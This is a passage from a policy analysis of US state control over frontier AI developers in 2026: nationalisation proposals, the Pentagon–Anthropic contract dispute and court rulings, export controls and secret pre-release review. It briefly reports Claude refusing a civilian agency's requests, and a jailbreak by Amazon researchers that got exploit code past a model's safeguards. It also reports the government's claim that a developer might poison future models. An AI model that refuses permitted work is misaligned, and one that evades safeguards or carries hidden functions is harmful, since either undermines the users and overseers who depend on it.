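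The Act may also need renewing. The extension that Rozenshtein described in February ran only through September 2026. The administration was still steering money from the Act to energy projects in late October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but that spending does not show that the power to compel companies is still in force. Both Democrats and free-market critics could resist renewal. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against Anthropic would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties already use it as an all-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

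President Truman tried a more direct method in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike in the middle of the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. Under the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which has since become the standard one, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

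The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but Truman's lawyers considered it too slow. Congress let that part lapse in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize a developer today would have to find another statute or persuade Congress to pass one.

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, which courts usually set at market value. Anthropic alone was valued at $380 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Regulation is much cheaper, because courts rarely make the government pay for a rule that only restricts what owners may do. This gives a government another reason to prefer soft nationalisation.

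### Shares without control

In the summer of 2026, much of the American debate about nationalisation was really about who should profit from AI. On 5 June, the day he signed Memorandum 11, Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares, as Buntz (2026) relates in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. By July there were reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, which Kalash (2026) mentions in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

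Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. His proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders frames this as a question of who will "own and control" the future. Altman rejected the 50% figure, according to an Associated Press report relayed by the socialist group Workers' Voice (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune.

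Calling the measure a tax may help the government avoid the Fifth Amendment's compensation requirement, which does not apply to taxes. But the companies would surely argue that a demand for half the stock of a few firms is really a taking.

Owning half of a company's stock might not give a public fund much control. At Anthropic, a fund with ordinary shares could not outvote the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the founders unless the law also gave it special rights, like those attached to the golden share in US Steel.

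Kalash still sees value in small, non-voting stakes. The returns could pay for public computing power or retraining workers, and the companies would gain some of the public legitimacy they lack. But the government would then profit whenever the companies did. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that this is what attracts the companies, and argue that developers expect to recover more through favourable policy than they give up in stock. Foreign customers might also object. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Buntz's readers in a LinkedIn post to expect the kind of distrust that Americans feel towards the Chinese company Huawei.

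The Democrats' midterm victories improve the prospects for public-ownership bills. Lau and colleagues put the party's margins at 259–173 or better in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, which is not enough to override a veto. Trump might not veto such a bill, though, since he has said his own voters' economic views "aren't that far apart" from those of Sanders.

### Money, people and chips

A national project would be expensive, but it would have precedents. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, or about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo moon programme took 0.8%, or about $244 billion. They calculated that spending on Apollo's scale, with most of the country's AI chips in one project, could produce a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would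 be roughly 10,000 times the size of the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 2,000 times California's threshold for a frontier model.

The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it, with the government using the Defense Production Act to give the orders priority. They also suggest requisitioning power from existing plants, which is more doubtful now that the Act's requisition powers have lapsed.

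On these figures, the government could probably afford the computing. Buying the developers as well would be harder to afford, since Anthropic's February valuation alone was more than a year and a half of Apollo-scale spending. The calculation also leaves out the effect on other users, because the project would absorb many of the chips that now run models for hospitals, banks and offices. Even with extra chips, a training run so much larger than any before it would need months of preliminary experiments, however much money is available.

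The state would find it harder to requisition researchers than chips. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to see joining the project as a duty, and some would. But frontier researchers have good outside options, and a security clearance normally requires American citizenship, which would exclude some of them. The resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic this year suggest that others would refuse to work on a secret military project, whatever the pay. Cheng and Katzke's more severe measures, such as travel restrictions and conscription, might keep researchers on the project, but it is much less clear that they would get good research out of people who wanted to leave.

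The project would also still depend on private companies. To get the developers' computing power, the government would have to take over capacity in data centres that belong to cloud companies and serve many other customers. Securing those sites would be a large job. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which was published with redactions, devotes separate chapters to physical security, the hardware and software supply chains, energy, signals that leak from the equipment, and staff.

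American law also cannot order TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to give the US government priority. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might finally push the United States into a national project. The same war would make it much harder for Nvidia to supply the chips.

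## The dispute over military use of Claude

A government can try to change a developer's decisions by using its power as a customer, without taking over the company. The Pentagon did this when it told Anthropic to give up its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far on whether a developer can keep such limits when the government objects.

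### The limits and the reasons for them

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who decided one of the two lawsuits, sets out this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

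Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract. The Pentagon does not seem to have considered the limits dangerous at first. While both limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not these two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

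Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, and that a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

A developer has better standing to make the argument about weapons than the one about surveillance. Anthropic knows how often Claude makes mistakes and under what conditions, so a general has good reason to listen. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind is mostly a political question, and Anthropic has no special authority on it, even if its answer is right.

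### What worried the Pentagon

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed a brief supporting the government. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, he says, commanders cannot be sure what the system will do when they need it.

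Two incidents made this worry more concrete. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put into the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

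Anthropic said the second incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. The first incident is harder to dismiss, because having to phone a company for permission during an operation is a problem for an officer even if the company always agrees.

Anthropic's best reply is that it never asked to approve individual operations. It stated both limits in advance, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the limits were unacceptable. Those offers make it unlikely that the company wanted to control military operations.

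### The break

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

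Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies whose computers it rents, since the largest of them also sell to the Pentagon.

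Michael then wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in California on 9 March. In the California case, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged there, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights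 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from a 2010 act and allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin held that the law is about covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

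The government's technical case had also largely failed. In his assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin pointed out that many other suppliers could try the same thing. Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

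This led Lin to find that the government had retaliated. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Michael had written in his own assessment that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

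The procedure was also poor. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain to Congress which alternatives the department considered. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

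Lin's ruling protects a developer that argues with the government in public, but it does not protect the developer's contract. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and she did not give Anthropic a right to sell on its own terms. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority applied 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 act that defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product.

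Katsas interpreted "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, training Claude to refuse some tasks manipulates how the product works. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not change his conclusion, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each with new training. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

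That last point is weaker than it sounds. The example the government relied on in Lin's court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two disputed limits were contract terms, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that Anthropic had used training to enforce them. The majority was concerned with what Anthropic might do in a later version.

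The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. They reasoned that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference, because Anthropic had been able to respond after the department sent its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth had still refused on 3 June to change his mind. They also did not think Hegseth had to examine every use of Claude by every contractor before making a "clean break".

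Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to apply to "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly summarizes her as saying that Anthropic did fit the definition.

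Lawyers who advise contractors found the majority's reading very broad. The National Law Review points out that a company that can cut off nonpaying customers could "deny" the government a service, and one that sends software updates could "manipulate" its product. On this reading, the government could treat ordinary features of commercial software as a supply-chain risk.

### How far the rulings conflict

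| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Cause of the designation | Retaliation for speech | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice before the designation | Required | Not required, because of the need to act quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside; permanent injunction | Designation stays in force |

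The judges largely agree about what the two laws say, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority pointed out that the department had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of advocacy, and had kept pursuing a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

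Both designations rest mainly on Michael's assessment, though, in which he cites Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for the increased risk, so it is hard to conclude that public criticism played no part. Most likely, the refusal caused the break and the publicity made the punishment harsher. That would support Lin's view of the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond replacing a supplier. It is less clear that it would undo the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which the department might have wanted anyway.

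### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the protections OpenAI said it had obtained "safety theater". By May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified networks.

OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but its agreement was amended to address surveillance of Americans on 2 March, the day before Hegseth formally designated Anthropic. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept from OpenAI, which had already agreed to its general principle, at least one limit stricter than the law.

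OpenAI got a weaker limit on weapons use than Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI's limit depends on existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic's would have applied regardless of that policy. Google's reported terms are weaker still.

The phrase "all lawful uses" therefore settles less than either side suggested in February. It determines who decides on uses the contract doesn't address, but a developer can still negotiate particular exceptions. A developer that accepts the phrase and then asks for exceptions seems to do better than one that refuses it, though protests by OpenAI's staff and customers also contributed to the company's amendment.

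OpenAI may be more exposed to the Washington ruling than Anthropic was, because it runs and updates its own safety filters and so has continuing control that Anthropic lacked. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, changing a filter on a system in use presumably does too. For now, the Pentagon's agreement to those terms protects OpenAI, rather than the court's reading of the law. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

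### What refusal costs

A developer may still refuse to remove its limits on military use. No court has ordered Anthropic to remove its own, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. But the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington ruling does not formally bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

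The rule may go further in practice. It covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" a contract, and the National Law Review asks whether this includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude. A company with shared staff and software may find it simplest to stop using Claude altogether. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries in the weeks before Lin first intervened.

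Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company has coped well so far, partly because her injunction blocked the worst measures. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer, or one that depended more on defence work, would probably have given in.

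Winning the remaining appeals would not restore Anthropic's place at the Pentagon. An analysis in Lawfare, written before Lin's decision, lists the ordinary ways to drop a supplier. The government can end contracts for convenience, decline to renew them, or tell a main contractor not to use Anthropic on a particular job. In extreme cases it can seek to debar the company through the usual procedure. Memorandum 11 gives agencies a further reason to do so. The appeals will decide whether a developer that refuses loses only its own Pentagon contracts or also its business with the Pentagon's other suppliers.

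The exclusion also hurts the military, which had come to rely on Claude. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two sides do not seem close to a settlement. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits described in Lin's opinion. If he was describing Anthropic's current terms accurately, the two sides have moved further apart since February. He may instead have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

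Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored clear evidence of retaliation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

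The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

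## Who decides when a model is released and who may use it

While Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing what a customer may do with a model, the US government also gained influence over when developers release their models and who may use them. In April 2026 developers made both decisions themselves. By August two had changed a launch because officials asked or ordered them to, although the White House still described its arrangements with the companies as voluntary.

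### Anthropic picks its own partners

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model was skilled at hacking. Only members of a programme for securing important software could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the members and set the price and conditions.

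In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the list, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Its reasons were security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others. The government's agreement therefore seems to have mattered before any published rule gave the government a part in the decision.

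### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day of that expansion. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop the classified benchmark that the NSA's director uses to designate covered frontier models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered.

If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access before the first outside companies receive the model as "trusted partners". News reports often mistakenly count the 30 days back from public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming on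 the last day.

The order's denial of any mandatory licensing covers only what officials do under the section on frontier models. A later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

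The directive gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the directive denied foreign hackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

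In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the way Anthropic had responded to problems with the release. Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders had no good way to choose between the two accounts.

The likely legal basis is the Commerce Department's export control system. It covers technology as well as goods, and treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. New controls normally go through public notice and comment, but the department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. Lawfare considers this framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain designation.

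The department regularly uses such letters to control chip exports to China, but a chip physically leaves the country. When someone in London uses Fable 5, they send questions and get answers, and the weights stay where they are. An essay for the Harvard Law Review therefore casts doubt on whether Anthropic was "releasing" the model to foreign users in the legal sense. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

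The directive also bypassed the kind of consultation that the June order requires before the NSA's director designates a covered model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review preceded the letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global. Perhaps as a result, the NSA itself lost access to Mythos, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*.

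Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls on its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside government testers, warn promptly of serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research.

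The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says some of these commitments continued work it was already doing with the government. But it made the new ones while the government was keeping its best product off the market, so calling them "voluntary" overstates how free Anthropic was to refuse.

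In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should have the power to block releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. It objected that one narrow jailbreak had been enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it thought that this standard would stop almost every new frontier model.

### OpenAI's launch and Gold Eagle

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general launch followed the next day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

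Google's experience was easier. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on 21 July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and mentions no delay. Meta took longer to agree to voluntary review. In June the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing it to accept, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed.

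In July CNBC reported that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would require companies to get Washington's approval before giving any partner early access to a new model. That would put Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in doubt. The report relies on one anonymous source, as Quartz notes in its summary. The June order did call for a clearinghouse, but its job was to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. If CNBC is right, the government would be able to veto partners rather than choose them jointly with the companies.

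A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's decision in June to restore access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations. The statement fits GPT-5.6 better, since OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request.

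### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. The June order requires the benchmark to be classified but lets the White House decide whether to publish the framework.

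Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people at the meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes open-weight models, and its terms place no restrictions on them after release. The government wants models that are nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

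Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, this last condition could matter a lot, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, often well before release. Limiting staff access for up to 30 days could slow that work, and would go further than the 14 days Anthropic later chose for itself. The June directive had no such effect because American staff could keep using the models, and thezvi argues that shutting out the public may even have sped up development slightly by freeing computing power.

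The order and the reported practice differ on several points:

| Question | Text of the June order | What happened or what sources reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks |
| Who decides? | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies review models; the Commerce Department acted alone against Anthropic |
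| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with a nearly finished model |
| Who chooses the early users? | Developer and government together | OpenAI gave the government its list; Gold Eagle would reportedly require approval |
| Can the government stop a release? | The order creates no such power | Export controls stopped two models; a request delayed GPT-5.6's general launch by 13 days |

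### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that these steps add up to licensing. The administration sets the standards for a model, decides who can have it early and tells the company when it can go on sale, without a statute. Conner argues that the June directive changed the meaning of every later request, because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the government take away a rival's model. He does not claim that any one step amounted to licensing, or that acting against Mythos was necessarily wrong.

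Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would in effect make preapproval mandatory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained to Nolan about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

hightechir explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order's own incentives also favour taking part. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so a developer that stays away gives up a commercial advantage. The same post also considers the possibility that a voluntary framework could become irrelevant. That outcome looked less likely after 12 June.

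From 12 to 30 June, "licensing" was accurate, because Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two models. For other launches the word overstates the legal constraint, since no law would have punished OpenAI for going ahead. It also implies protections that frontier developers mostly lack, even though they bear most of the burden of a licence. People who apply for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision by some date and appeal if they lose.

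The secrecy is partly justified, because a public benchmark would tell attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score low on it. A Semafor columnist attributes the secrecy around the framework to officials not having worked out much worth hiding yet, and compares the present to the early days of aviation. He may well be right, but if the rules are still rough, outside experts could help improve them, and companies are already planning launches around them.

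The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should stay classified. But it points out that without a published process, people can suspect that an approved company has friends in the White House or that a blocked one has enemies there. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts when the Commerce Department acted, so suspicion of favouritism was bound to arise. Conner imagines the government approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and secretly turning down the other.

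### Small developers, foreign users and appeals

Most small developers probably fall outside the framework because their models are not state of the art, but they cannot be sure while that term has no clear definition. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Those that did not would have to decide whether to opt in to rules they had never seen, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised that morning.

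Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the review, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exemption also means that the review doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months, so a 30-day review that applies only to closed models could use up about a seventh of their lead.

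A partial remedy would be to publish a rough first test, such as an amount of computing power, and keep the detailed benchmark secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes this so that developers at least know whether they are due for a review. The public test would have to change often, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power.

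Foreign users have even less protection. The June directive treated allies like adversaries, and Trump refused a British request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The British defence think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that allies now know they can lose access to a frontier model overnight. It expects them to work harder on building their own models and to rely more on open-weight ones. The most popular open-weight family on Hugging Face is Alibaba's Qwen, so American controls may be pushing some foreign customers towards China. RUSI does not object to governments inspecting models, but it contrasts the American threshold, which outsiders cannot see, with the EU's powers of access, which are set out in a published law.

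An appeal is difficult when the rules and reasons are secret. When Anthropic challenged its supply-chain designation, the judges could compare the Pentagon's written assessment with a statute. In June the company had a letter with no detailed reasons and a product losing customers every day, so a quick settlement was worth more than a favourable ruling months later. The June order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials struck a hospital or bank off a partner list, it would have no published standard to cite and might never learn that it had been on the list.

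### Since October

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House Accord does not answer those questions, nor do the deadlines that officials and the companies set for it at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they also discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in cryptography and repeated the government's view that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

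The midterm elections may change more, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Conner wanted Congress to hold hearings on the export controls and the GPT-5.6 launch, and suggested that the next Congress hold them if this one would not. Democratic-led committees could demand to see the framework. If they ask the developers instead, November's executive order on contractors gives the White House early warning of the request and a chance to withhold some communications.

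Congress could also replace the framework. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal system. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the restriction. Under a law like that, Lutnick could perhaps still have taken Fable 5 offline on a Friday evening, but he would have had to give his reasons, and Anthropic could have asked a judge to review them. Trump could veto such a law, and the Democrats could not override him on their own.

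## How China directs private AI companies

When the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export law in a way nobody had tried before. China's government has far more ways to pressure a private company. Yet China's leading AI developers remain formally private, and many publish their model weights. China is therefore the best available test of whether strong state control requires the state to own developers or keep their work secret.

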